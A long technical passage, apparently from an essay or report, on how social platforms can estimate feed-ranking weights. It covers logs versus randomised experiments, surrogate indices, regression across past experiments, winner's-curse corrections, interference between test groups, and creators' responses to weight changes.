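The evidence supports using logs to suggest which weights to test, but not to set the weights directly. It is strongest for common actions by established users and weakest for new users and new features, which have little history to adjust for.

### The test that would settle it

A platform could measure the bias in the weights it estimates from logs by comparing them with estimates from an experiment that randomly perturbs the weights, like the one at ShareChat. Both sets of estimates should use the same definition of retention, the same period and similar users, and the analysts working from the logs shouldn't see the experimental results until they have finished their estimates.

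The experiment shows how raising each weight changes the number of clicks, replies and other actions, as well as retention. Multiplying the changes in actions by the coefficients from the logs gives a predicted change in retention for each weight:

predicted change = Σ *b*ⱼ × (change in action *j*)

If the coefficients are right, and posts affect retention only through these actions, the predictions should match the measured changes apart from noise. If the coefficients are all wrong by the same factor, the predictions will be wrong by that factor too, but the ranking will still be correct.

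Suppose a higher reply weight gives the average user 0.1 more replies and 0.5 fewer clicks a month. With the true effects from the earlier example, 0.08 active days per reply and 0.01 per click, the average user gains 0.003 active days. The biased estimates from the logs, 0.11 and 0.06, predict a loss of 0.019 days. With 10 million users split equally between two arms and a standard deviation of 10 days, the standard error of the difference is about 0.006 days. The platform couldn't detect the true gain, but the result would probably be far enough from the predicted loss to reject the estimates from the logs. An experiment can therefore need far fewer users to show that weights are badly biased than to find the best weights.

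A mismatch could also mean that posts affect retention in ways not reflected in the counted actions. The platform could give another group of users the log-based weights and compare its retention with that of a group given the experiment-based weights.

The chronological holdouts that Cunningham and colleagues describe allow only a crude version of this test, because many sets of coefficients could predict the same overall gap in retention.

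No published study appears to have fully compared weights estimated from observational data with weights estimated from experiments. Amazon tested weights based on observational estimates in a live experiment, but didn't compare them with weights estimated from randomised changes. ShareChat came closest, but it hasn't published how its original correlational weights would have performed in its randomised log.

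## Using past experiments to predict effects on retention

A large platform has the results of thousands of finished experiments. Each one randomised a change, so it avoids the confounding that distorts estimates from logs. Most measured clicks, replies and watch time fairly precisely, but very few measured retention well. The platform can still treat each experiment as one data point and plot its effect on replies against its effect on retention. If the changes that raised replies also tended to raise retention, replies should probably have a larger ranking weight.

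### Three routes from one metric to another

Suppose a two-week test raises replies by 1 per cent, and the platform wants to know what that will do to retention in six months. Cunningham describes three ways to answer:

- **Prior judgement.** People who know the product estimate the effect from experience.
- **Correlation across users.** The analyst checks whether users who reply more this month are more active in later months.
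- **Correlation across experiments.** The analyst checks whether past changes that raised replies also raised retention.

He generally prefers the last of these but warns that it needs careful interpretation. Someone still has to judge which past experiments resemble the new one.

### The surrogate index

The best-known method uses correlation across users. Medical researchers have long used early measurements, such as tumour size, as surrogates for outcomes that take years to observe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. For a feed, the calculation would go as follows:

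1. In historical data, fit a model that predicts six-month retention from a user's first two weeks of clicks, replies and visits.
2. Apply the model to every user in a new two-week test.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

The result equals the long-term effect under two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that treatment and control users with the same short-term outcomes have the same average long-term retention. *Comparability* means that the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the historical data as in the new test.

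Surrogacy fails if a change in ranking weights affects retention in some way that the short-term metrics miss. It also fails if an unmeasured trait, such as attachment to the platform, affects both the short-term metrics and retention. Other estimates from logs have the same problem.

Another problem is that a ranking change usually stays in place after the test and keeps affecting users for months. Two weeks of metrics can't reflect effects that haven't happened yet. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* proposes a version of the method for permanent changes, in which the prediction also depends on which treatment the user receives.

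The index gives very precise estimates. If the short-term metrics explain 4 per cent of the variance in six-month retention, the predictions have a fifth of retention's standard deviation, so the confidence interval is a fifth as wide as one for retention itself. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such intervals leave out the error from wrong assumptions. Participants at their workshop found it hard to improve on a much simpler predictor, the short-run effect on the long-run metric itself, perhaps multiplied by a constant. But that predictor isn't always available. A two-week test, for example, has no obvious short-run version of monthly active users.

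### When a click changes its meaning

A correlation across users can mislead when a new ranking promotes clickbait. Suppose that in the logs, users have 0.06 more active days for each extra click a month. A new weight set adds two clicks a month per user, mostly on misleading headlines, and each added click reduces active days by 0.02. The index predicts a gain of 0.12 days, but the true effect is a loss of 0.04. The prediction is wrong because the index was fitted to clicks under the old ranking, and the new ranking changed what people clicked on.

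In *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024) define surrogacy strictly, requiring the connection between short-term and long-term outcomes to be the same under every algorithm. They relax this condition by splitting expected long-term reward into a part that short-term metrics predict and a part that also depends on the items shown. Their estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds or if their model correctly predicts how the reward differs between items. On experimental data from a music streaming service, the method was more accurate than the existing alternatives that don't need a long experiment.

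### Regression across experiments

Past experiments offer a way round this problem, because they show what happened to retention when a change in the product moved clicks. The analyst regresses each experiment's long-run effect on its short-run effects. But the experiments supply only estimates:

measured effect = true effect + sampling error

The sampling errors in an experiment's measured effects on clicks and retention are correlated. If chance puts a few more loyal users in the treatment group, that group will have more clicks and better retention even if the change did nothing. Cunningham simulated 20 A/A tests, in which both groups get the same product. Each test had a million users, and the correlation between the two metrics across users was 0.8. Regressing one measured effect on the other consistently gave a statistically significant slope of around 0.8, although every true effect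 was zero.

Now suppose the changes have real effects. Across experiments, the true effects on clicks and on retention each have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.3, so changes that raise clicks tend to lower retention. The sampling errors also have variance 1, but their covariance is +0.8.

True slope = −0.3 / 1 = −0.3

Naive slope = (−0.3 + 0.8) / (1 + 1) = +0.25

The naive regression gives a slope of 0.25, which has the wrong sign. This is the average of the true slope (−0.3) and the slope across users (0.8), weighted equally because half the variance in measured click effects is noise. A regression across small experiments therefore reintroduces much of the user-level confounding that the analyst wanted to avoid.

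Adding experiments makes the wrong answer more precise. If the analyst knows the error covariance, subtracting the errors' contribution gives the right answer:

(0.5 − 0.8) / (2 − 1) = −0.3

The next table shows approximate 95 per cent ranges for both estimates, assuming normally distributed effects.

| Number of experiments | Naive slope | Slope after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 to 0.44 | −0.79 to 0.19 |
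| 1,000 | 0.19 to 0.31 | −0.45 to −0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 to 0.27 | −0.35 to −0.25 |

The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. With 100 experiments, the analyst couldn't tell whether clicks help or hurt retention.

Larger experiments reduce the bias itself, because sampling error shrinks as the number of users grows.

| Users per experiment | Error variance | Error covariance | Naive slope |
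|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1 | 0.8 | +0.25 |
| 4 times as many | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| 10 times as many | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| 100 times as many | 0.01 | 0.008 | −0.29 |

The right slope also depends on what it is used for. To predict retention from a newly measured click effect, the analyst should multiply that effect by −0.15, because half the variance in measured click effects is noise. A ranking weight should reflect how a real change in clicks affects retention, and the slope for that is −0.3.

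### Netflix's estimators

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) presents three ways to remove the shared error, drawing on work on instrumental variables. An instrument is a source of variation that changes the short-term metric and is unrelated to users' traits. Here, the instrument is the random assignment in each experiment.

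| Estimator | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Total covariance | Subtracts the error covariance from the observed covariance | The same user-level covariance in every experiment, known precisely |
| Jackknife instrumental variables | Pairs each user's outcomes with an effect estimated from everyone else in that experiment, so no user's luck counts on both sides | User-level data from every experiment, which can be costly to process |
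| Limited-information maximum likelihood | Rescales the metrics until their errors are equal and uncorrelated, then fits the line with the smallest perpendicular distances | The same user-level covariance everywhere, and no effect on retention except through the short-term metrics |

The last condition matters a great deal. In the example above, clicks explain only 9 per cent of the variance in true retention effects, so most of the effect bypasses clicks. Limited-information maximum likelihood would then give a slope of −1, while the other two estimators would still give −0.3. The −0.3 slope is the effect of clicks on retention only if the part of the retention effect that bypasses clicks is unrelated to the change in clicks.

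The bias is large in Netflix's data. Across 96 comparisons of a treatment with a control, the naive slope was about 50 per cent steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. Subtracting the error covariance reduced the median bias by about 63 per cent. Bibaut and colleagues had to measure the bias against their own corrected estimate from the full-sized experiments, so this reduction shows that the correction gives similar answers at different sample sizes, but not that those answers are right. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues say in a blog post, *Improve Your Next Experiment by Learning Better Proxy Metrics From Past Experiments* (2024), that Netflix teams use these models to develop proxy metrics.

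### Splitting experiments and keeping the strongest

Cunningham describes a simpler remedy, which is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then estimate the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on retention from the other. The errors in the two estimates are then independent. In the example, halving the users doubles the error variance to 2, so the slope becomes −0.3/(1 + 2), or −0.1, which has the right sign but is too shallow to use as a weight. Dividing instead by the covariance between the two halves' click effects, which is 1 on average, brings the slope back to −0.3.

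*Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) uses past experiments as instruments and adds a penalty that limits how many experiments the estimate uses. Cunningham interprets this as keeping only the experiments with the strongest effects, where noise matters least. The estimate then depends on unusually large changes, which may affect retention differently from a small adjustment to a weight. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the jackknife to nonlinear relationships.

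### When the correction makes things worse

Many platforms want the slopes only to choose a proxy from a list of candidates, and removing the shared error can make that choice less reliable. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example with two candidates. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north-star metric and proxy B has 0.8, so A is better. A also has the larger error covariance, 1.0 against 0.4. Before correction, A therefore leads by 2.0 to 1.2. An exact correction reduces the lead to 1.0 against 0.8, but the noise from having few experiments is as large as before. Because the gap is a quarter of the size, the platform needs 16 times as many experiments to pick A equally reliably.

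Provenzano tested this on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies from the online fashion retailer Zalando. The north-star metric was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks, and only about 10 per cent of the variance in its measured effects came from true effects. Proxies with a larger shared error also tended to track true profit effects better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method ordered 81.7 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 73.0 per cent for the slope from the total-covariance method and 85.4 per cent for a milder correction that adjusted only for noise in the proxy.

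When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated world, the uncorrected method fell to 60.2 per cent. This suggests that the method works only when the user-level link has the same direction as the true one. With clickbait the two have opposite directions, so leaving the error in would favour the wrong proxy. Ranking weights also depend on the sizes of the slopes, not just their order, so a platform setting weights still needs a correction. At Zalando's level of noise, though, slopes estimated from 262 experiments would be very imprecise.

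### Which experiments belong in the sample

A slope from past experiments predicts the effect of a new change well only if the change resembles those experiments. Participants at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that surrogate indices work well only within one class of experiment, and that applying an index built from notification tests to ranking tests could be very misleading. One participant described how teams can also make a short-term metric a poor predictor by targeting it directly. If engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would rise, but there would be no reason to expect the usual long-term gain.

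Teams tend to stop harmful tests early, so the available long experiments include little data on weight sets that drive people away. The regression also requires at least as many experiments as metrics, and in practice many more, so platforms with only a handful of long ranking tests cannot use the method.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, account for differences between experiments by matching each new test to similar past ones. They use data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. To predict a new test's effect on day 55, they take its daily effects from days 6 to 19, find the past experiments with the most similar trajectories, usually about a quarter of those available, and fit the regression to those alone. The method predicted day-55 effects more accurately than forecasting the treatment and control averages separately and taking the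 difference.

Some of that accuracy may come from chance variation that affects both the predictions and the measured effects, because Hartog and colleagues compare the two on the same users. Provenzano found that this kind of scoring can greatly overstate performance. When he chose treatments and measured their benefit on the same Zalando customers, the uncorrected method's apparent benefit rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

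*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best proxy also depends on the size of the new test. With a larger test, analysts can use a noisier proxy that follows the north-star metric more closely.

### Metrics built to detect differences

A platform can also use past experiments to find a metric that needs fewer users to distinguish better arms from worse ones. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) describes how ShareChat used past experiments to measure how often each candidate metric gave a false positive, missed a real difference or showed a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

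In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) learn a weighted combination of short-term signals, choosing the weights that would have produced the smallest *p*-values in past experiments, with a penalty for disagreeing with the north-star metric. The best combinations raised statistical power by up to 78 per cent, or reached the same power with as little as 12 per cent of the users. At that rate, a test that needs 10.7 million users per arm when retention is the metric would need about 1.3 million with the learned combination.

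A signal can get a large weight simply because it is precise, so these weights are not estimates of how much each action contributes to retention. Provenzano also points out that the check against the north-star metric uses measured effects, so it includes the shared error. That may help explain why ShareChat's learnt reward rose in all three of the live tests described earlier while retention clearly rose in only one.

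### Blending the proxy with the north-star metric

At the end of a test, a platform usually has a precise estimate for the proxy and a noisy one for retention. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how to combine them. The decision metric is

*a* × (effect on proxy) + (1 − *a*) × (effect on north-star metric)

and the best weights are approximately proportional to

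[Σ + (1 + *z*²) × 2Ω/*n*]⁻¹ Γ

Σ is the covariance matrix of true effects across past experiments, Ω is the user-level covariance matrix, and *n* is the number of users per arm. Γ contains each metric's covariance with the true north-star effect, and *z* is the threshold for statistical significance. As *n* grows, the noise term disappears and all the weight moves to the north-star metric. In smaller tests, the noise term shifts weight towards the proxy.

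Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north-star metric. At the typical size of five million users per arm, the best blend was 52 per cent clicks and 48 per cent plays. It was all clicks below about two million users per arm, and about 90 per cent plays at 25 million. Retention is often harder to move than plays, so its share of the blend could well be smaller at the same sample size.

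In Chou's simulations, when launch decisions relied on the proxy alone, changes with no effect on the north-star metric were launched more often as the sample size increased, unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned. Larger samples made a change's effect on the proxy easier to detect, even though that effect had nothing to do with the north-star metric.

### Whether bias builds up over many launches

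A small bias might be harmless in one decision but add up over hundreds. Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, study this with a simple model of a platform that tunes one parameter, which could be a ranking weight. Each experiment tests moving the parameter one step up or down, and the platform launches the change if the measured effect is significantly positive. The true objective falls with the square of the parameter's distance from its best value.

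With an unbiased but noisy metric, the parameter drifts towards the best value and then fluctuates around it. If the metric is a biased proxy, the parameter does the same around the proxy's own best value, which is μ steps from the true one. The bias therefore never averages out, but it doesn't grow without limit.

Suppose the unbiased metric leaves the parameter with a variance of 4, so it is typically two steps from the best value. A proxy with four times the signal-to-noise ratio reduces the variance to 1 and adds μ² for the bias. The proxy gives the better long-run result if

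μ² + 1 < 4

which means its peak must be less than about 1.7 steps from the true one. The loss rises with the square of the bias but only in proportion to the noise, so Ting and Hung suggest that a well-tuned system should put more effort into reducing bias. This is a theoretical result for one parameter and a fixed objective. To apply it, a platform would need to know how far the proxy's best weights are from those that maximise retention, which is what it is trying to find out.

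### Airbnb's combination of short tests and history

For a change in ranking, clicks and replies may be the wrong surrogates. Users never see the weights, only the items the ranker shows them. Shi, Yuan and colleagues, in *Beyond the Experiment Window*, use this fact at Airbnb, where a test of a new search ranker lasts about a month. They treat the set of search results as the surrogate and use older data to learn how results affect later bookings. The method has four main steps:

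1. Estimate how likely the old and new rankers are to show each set of results to a given user.
2. In the historical data, model how the results shown in each week affect bookings in that week and later, and reweight them to match what the new ranker would show.
3. Apply the model to the users in the test, allowing for differences in season and in the mix of users.
4. Add the predicted later bookings to those measured during the test.

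The method needs three assumptions. First, among users with the same recorded history, which ranker a user gets must be effectively random. Second, the ranker must affect bookings only through the results it shows. Third, similar users must respond alike in the historical data and in the test.

So far, the evidence comes only from simulations. When estimating a 12-week effect from a shorter test, the method had less bias and a smaller error than a standard surrogate index. But Shi and colleagues built the simulated data so that the ranker worked only through the results. Leaving out an important changing factor, such as a user's intention to book, also biased the estimates.

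The idea suits ranking weights well, because the weights affect users through what they see. But with 35 posts chosen from thousands, almost no two users see the same feed, so the platform would have to summarise each feed by, for example, its topics and average quality. Surrogacy would then have to hold for the summary, and the original problem would return if the summary left out clickbait.

### From conversion factors to ranking weights

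Cunningham calls the slopes from a corrected regression "conversion factors". Multiplying the measured change in each action by its factor and adding up the results gives a best estimate of the effect on retention. The factors can also be used directly as ranking weights, under the same conditions as the coefficients from logs.

Experiment reports usually give changes as percentages, so the analyst must first convert them to effects per action. Suppose the average user makes 5 replies and 200 clicks a month, and that 1 per cent more replies adds 0.004 active days while 1 per cent more clicks adds 0.02. Using these numbers directly would make a click's weight five times a reply's. But 1 per cent is 0.05 replies or 2 clicks, so each extra reply adds 0.08 active days and each extra click adds 0.01. The reply's weight should therefore be eight times the click's.

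The past experiments also need to have changed replies by changing which posts people saw. A larger reply button might raise replies without affecting the feed, so its effect on retention is weak evidence of the value of showing posts that people are likely to answer. Even ranking tests may not separate the effects of different actions. If every test that added one reply also added ten likes, the regression could estimate their combined value but not how to divide it between the two weights.

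The estimated factors may also be too imprecise to settle how items should be ranked. In the earlier example, item B should rank above item A if a reply is worth more than five clicks. Suppose the estimated factors are 0.08 for a reply, with a standard error of 0.02, and 0.01 for a click, with a standard error of 0.004. The estimated advantage of a reply over five clicks is then 0.03 days, with a standard error of about 0.028 if the errors are independent. This favours B, but the estimate is too imprecise to be confident that B should rank higher.

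A platform can avoid some of these difficulties by using the factors to predict retention for each arm of a new experiment, rather than putting them in the ranking formula. It tests several weight sets, measures how each changes clicks and replies, and searches for the set with the highest predicted retention. The measured changes include the effects of diversity rules and longer sessions.

Both uses depend on the relationship between an action and retention staying the same as the weights change. Past tests may have raised replies by showing people more of their friends' posts. If the platform then increases the reply weight sharply, the extra replies may come from ragebait, but the old conversion factor would still predict a gain in retention. Small weight changes are less likely to cause this problem, and the platform could re-estimate the factor by running long experiments at the new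 weights before changing them further.

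## Checking a chosen weight set before and after launch

A weight set chosen by search or regression usually comes with an estimated gain in retention. That estimate is probably too high. Even if it is accurate for the users in the test, it may not hold when everyone gets the new weights, or a year later.

### Why the best arm looks better than it is

Suppose a platform tests 20 weight sets on a million users each, and about 60 per cent of users return the next day. Each set's measured return rate then has a standard error of 0.049 percentage points. Suppose also that the sets' true effects, relative to the average set, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points.

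The highest of 20 normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The measured results have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.049²), or 0.057, so the winner will appear about 0.107 points better than the average set. Its true advantage will average only 0.029 points because noise has usually raised the winner's measured result, an effect called the winner's curse.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates two versions of the winner's curse and relates them to regret, the loss from choosing the wrong arm. In the example, the truly best of the 20 sets is on average 0.056 points above the mean.

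| Quantity | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's estimate minus the winner's true effect | 0.107 − 0.029 | 0.078 |
| Winner's estimate minus the best arm's true effect | 0.107 − 0.056 | 0.051 |
| Regret | 0.056 − 0.029 | 0.027 |

The first quantity always equals the sum of the other two. The right correction depends on which of the three the platform cares about. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected averages did best for picking an arm. Corrections help forecast the winner's performance, but many also add noise, sometimes so much that the platform can no longer tell whether the winner beats the current weights.

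**Shrinkage** is the cheapest correction. It multiplies each estimate by

variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of the error)

which here is 0.0009/0.0033, or 0.27. The winner's 0.107 becomes 0.029, the right answer on average. When all the arms are the same size, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so it improves the forecast without changing the choice.

The platform has to estimate the variance of true effects from past experiments, and a few unusually large effects can make a single shrinkage factor misleading. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) use a hybrid method that shrinks large estimates proportionally less. They tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with taking the first result at face value, a single shrinkage factor cut the average error by 12 per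 cent and the hybrid method by 21 per cent. The repeat results were noisy too, so no method could have brought the measured error to zero.

This kind of shrinkage accounts for choosing among different changes, but not for testing one change several times and reporting only the tests it passed. A team might be tempted to do that with a weight set it favours.

**A fresh test** compares the winner with the current weights on users who played no part in choosing it. The luck that helped it win doesn't affect these users' results, so the new estimate is unbiased. The platform must size this test for the shrunken gain. If the current weights are about average, a test designed to detect a gain of 0.107 points needs 3.4 million users per arm, but one designed to detect the likelier gain of 0.029 points needs about 46 million.

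**Cross-validation** reuses data from the original experiment. The platform divides the users into, say, ten parts, picks the best weight set using nine of them and measures it on the tenth, then repeats this for each part. The chosen set may differ between rounds, so the average measures how well the selection procedure works rather than how good any one set is.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, use this at Netflix to compare rules for deciding what to launch. With the default settings of their simulation, their formulas imply that the uncorrected method estimates a rule's return at twice its true value, while ten-part cross-validation understates the return by about 3.5 per cent because each choice uses only nine-tenths of the data. Adding more experiments of the same size does not reduce the uncorrected method's overestimate,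 because each experiment has the same bias.

Across 123 past Netflix tests, the uncorrected method rated one new rule far above another, but cross-validation rated them about equal. Chou and colleagues estimated that their recommended rule would have raised the total gain in the north-star metric by 33 per cent over the existing rule. The evidence for an improvement was suggestive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. Netflix adopted the rule partly because it was easy to implement.

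### What a random split of users misses

All of these corrections assume that one group's weights don't affect the other group. On a social platform they do.

Suppose a higher reply weight raises retention by 0.04 points among the people whose feeds it ranks. They also write more replies, which bring other people back. If everyone had the new weights, the extra replies would add another 0.06 points. In a test on a random half of users, both groups receive about half of the extra replies, which raises retention by 0.03 points in each. The test therefore shows a gain of 0.04 points, while a full launch would raise retention by 0.10. If the extra replies were abusive, the launch could turn out worse than the test.

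A treated user's shares can also change what untreated friends do, because people often pass on what they see a friend share, as the Facebook experiment on shared links showed.

The test groups can also affect each other through the prediction models, which platforms keep retraining, usually on data from every group. If new weights show more recent posts, the models learn sooner which of those posts people like, and this also improves the ranking under the old weights. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

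Brennan and colleagues looked for leakage through the training data in a test that promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries on a large recommender system. Among the control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people's tastes overlapped more with those of treated countries. Leakage would produce this pattern and make the promotion look less effective than it was. The evidence is a correlation across countries, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous.

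### How large the error can be

*A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments* (Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan, 2022) gives an example from hotel booking. Three hotels have one room each, and two users visit the site. Each user books the first-ranked hotel with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4 and the third with 1/8, if that hotel's room is still available. Algorithm 1 ranks the hotels A, B, C, and algorithm 2 ranks them C, B, A.

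If both users get algorithm 1, they compete for hotel A's only room, and each makes 0.711 bookings on average. In a test that gives each user a different algorithm, they compete less, and the user with algorithm 1 makes 0.781 bookings on average. The test therefore overstates algorithm 1's performance by about 10 per cent.

Goli and colleagues estimated that the bias on a real travel site reached 15 per cent for clicks and 29 per cent for bookings. The site never gave the algorithm to all its users, so they compared the test results with a model's prediction of a full launch. The model relies on items, like hotel B in the example, that rank nearly the same under the algorithm as across the whole experiment, because interference barely affects them.

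Posts don't sell out, so a social feed avoids this problem. But it can have the other kind of interference that Goli and colleagues describe, which occurs when a ranker uses an item's total popularity as an input. Likes from one group then move the item up in the other group's feeds.

Interference can reverse a result. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) reports a field experiment on the short-video platform Weixin Channels. The standard comparison of treated and untreated creators showed a significant gain, but a comparison free of interference showed a significant loss. Some of the exposure that treated creators gained came at the expense of untreated ones. This test split creators, so it doesn't show how often a test that splits users gets the sign wrong.

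### Designs that separate the groups

Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to reduce symbiosis bias. Two of them also reduce other kinds of interference.

| Design | Interference it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries | Shared training data, and replies and shares if friends are in the same cluster | Less precise estimates, and some leakage between clusters |
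| Train each group's model only on that group's data | Shared training data | Less data for each model, which may hurt one group more |
| Split the content as well as the users | Shared training data, and competition between creators in different groups | Less content for each user to see |

In their simulations, splitting both sides usually removed the most bias at the default settings and clustering the least, although clustering didn't deprive the models of data or content. The simulations had only 100 users and 1,000 items, so they are a better guide to how the designs fail than to how large the error would be on a large platform.

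Splitting the content measurably reduces viewing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, ran tests at Snap in which every group had the same ranking policy, so any difference came from the design. With 10 per cent of viewers in the group, reducing its share of creators from 70 to 10 per cent cut the time people spent viewing new content from unfamiliar creators by 12.3 per cent. In a smaller group, with 2 per cent of both viewers and creators, that time fell by 29.8 per cent. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

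One might expect this loss to disappear on a platform with billions of posts, since 10 per cent of them is still a huge number. Shen and colleagues show that it depends on how rare the best matches are. If a few posts suit a viewer far better than all the others, the loss approaches

1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of posts that remains and a smaller α means more extreme differences in quality. With p = 0.1 and α = 10, the viewer's best match is 21 per cent worse however large the platform is.

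Both arms of a test have this loss, and it cancels out only if having fewer posts affects both weight sets equally. The design also works better for recommended videos than for posts from friends, because a random split would hide many friends from each other.

### Producers respond to the weights everyone gets

An ordinary test, however large, measures the new weights on posts that people made for the old ones. If 1 per cent of users have the new weights, a creator who adapts to them gains with that 1 per cent of the audience and may lose with the other 99 per cent. Few creators would bother, and most wouldn't know that a test was running. After a full launch, a creator who adapts gains with the whole audience.

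A ranking change can seriously affect what people produce. According to leaked Facebook documents quoted by Milli and colleagues, European political parties felt that a 2018 ranking change had forced them to make their communications more negative. This is the parties' own account and includes no estimate of the effect on users.

Google has measured a producer response more directly. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a test on a short-video platform, giving each arm the same percentage of the content as of the users. One arm reserved places for new and little-seen videos. The researchers counted the positive interactions each video gained after its initial help. The arm with reserved places had 58.5 per cent more videos that gained over 1,000 of these interactions within seven days. The gap widened over time, and the researchers also found that providers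 in that arm were creating more videos that later found an audience.

A separate four-week test hid a random share of the videos from some users. The number of daily visitors who had a satisfying interaction fell, and the loss grew over the course of the test. Together, the two tests suggest that a ranking change can affect retention by changing how much good content there is, an effect that an experiment splitting only users would miss. Neither test changed the weights on clicks or replies.

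Kuaishou's international app Kwai has also used this design. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes tests there that track the number of daily active creators alongside viewer metrics. Such tests probably still understate the response to a full launch, when creators can read about the new weights and copy what works for others.

### Value, noise and gaming in one model

Milli and colleagues bring the producers into the choice of weights. Their model has one user and two producers, each with one item. One item is more valuable to the user, where value means how the user would judge it on reflection. The platform predicts several behaviours for each item and ranks the two by a weighted sum. Each prediction is the sum of four parts:

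prediction = value + behaviour-specific bias + noise + producer's effort

Three properties of a behaviour then matter:

- **Value-faithfulness**, VFⱼ, is how much higher the prediction for behaviour *j* is on average for the better item. People may click on good and bad items alike but mostly like the good ones, so likes are more faithful.
- **Variance**, Σⱼ, is the noise in the prediction. It tends to be larger for behaviours with little training data.
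- **Strategy-robustness**, Aⱼ, is how costly it is for a producer to inflate the behaviour without improving the item. An effort of *e* costs ½Aⱼ*e*².

If neither producer tries to game the ranking, the better item comes first with probability

Φ( Σ *w*ⱼVFⱼ / √(2 Σ *w*ⱼ²Σⱼ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the large sigmas mean a sum over behaviours. The best weights maximise the fraction, which gives

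*w*ⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / Σⱼ

This has the same form as the earlier two-signal formula, but with prediction noise in the denominator. For example, if likes have a faithfulness of 0.20 and a variance of 0.010, the ratio is 20. If clicks have a faithfulness of 0.10 and a variance of 0.002, the ratio is 50, so clicks should get 2.5 times the weight of likes even though they are half as faithful. These weights put the better item first 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95.8 per cent for weights proportional to faithfulness alone.

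Now let the producers compete. Each raises its effort on a behaviour until a little more would cost as much as it gains in the chance of ranking first. That happens at

*e*ⱼ = *f* × *w*ⱼ / Aⱼ

where *f* measures how close the contest is. Producers put more effort into behaviours that have large weights and are cheap to inflate. Both producers make the same effort, so it cancels out in the ranking. The best weights for the user are therefore the same as before and don't depend on how easy a behaviour is to game.

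But producers have spent effort and gained nothing. The best weights for them shift towards behaviours that are hard to game. Noise has a less regular effect, because gaming is pointless both when luck decides the ranking and when the better item is almost certain to win.

The conclusion that gaming doesn't hurt users assumes that gaming is equally hard for both producers and that their effort changes the predictions without changing the item's value. If a clickbait publisher can inflate clicks more easily than a newspaper, their efforts no longer cancel out. If writing for clicks makes an article worse, users lose even when the items are ranked in the right order. Both problems seem likely on a real platform, in which case protecting users would be another reason to reduce the weight on easily gamed behaviours.

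#### The test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues applied the formula to a public dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They used the "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured the faithfulness of each of the other five reactions by its correlation with "love". For each month of 2017, they estimated the weights and used them to rank the next month's links, considering only links with at least 100,000 views.

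They compared three weight sets. One followed the formula, one used faithfulness but ignored noise, and one was Facebook's own, which gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The formula's weights favoured "love" and "wow", and the faithfulness-only weights favoured "love" and "like". The top links under the formula's weights had the highest total value, the least misinformation and the best-quality sources.

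The gain in value supports giving noisy predictions less weight. It is weaker evidence about users' real preferences, because the researchers defined value through the same reactions they used for ranking. The lower level of misinformation is more persuasive, because independent fact-checkers identified the misinformation and the formula didn't target it. Facebook had added random noise to the dataset to protect privacy, so allowing for noise might help less with the company's own data. The test reranked old links and didn't measure retention or how publishers would respond.

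### Why good weights go out of date

Retraining the prediction models can change a weight's effect on the ranking. With a reply weight of 8, item B in the earlier example leads item A by 0.44 to 0.38. If a retrained model halves all its reply predictions, A leads by 0.34 to 0.32, even though the posts and users are the same. The platform can detect the change by comparing predicted replies with actual ones, and correct it by doubling the weight.

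A change in accuracy is harder to spot because the average prediction may stay the same. In Milli and colleagues' formula, halving the variance of a prediction doubles its best weight. A platform that improves its reply model and keeps the old reply weight would lose some of the benefit.

The meaning of an action can change too. Replies may become a worse sign of value once creators learn to provoke them, and new users may arrive in large numbers and respond differently from the people in the original test. Rescaling can't correct for either change, so the platform has to estimate the weights again.

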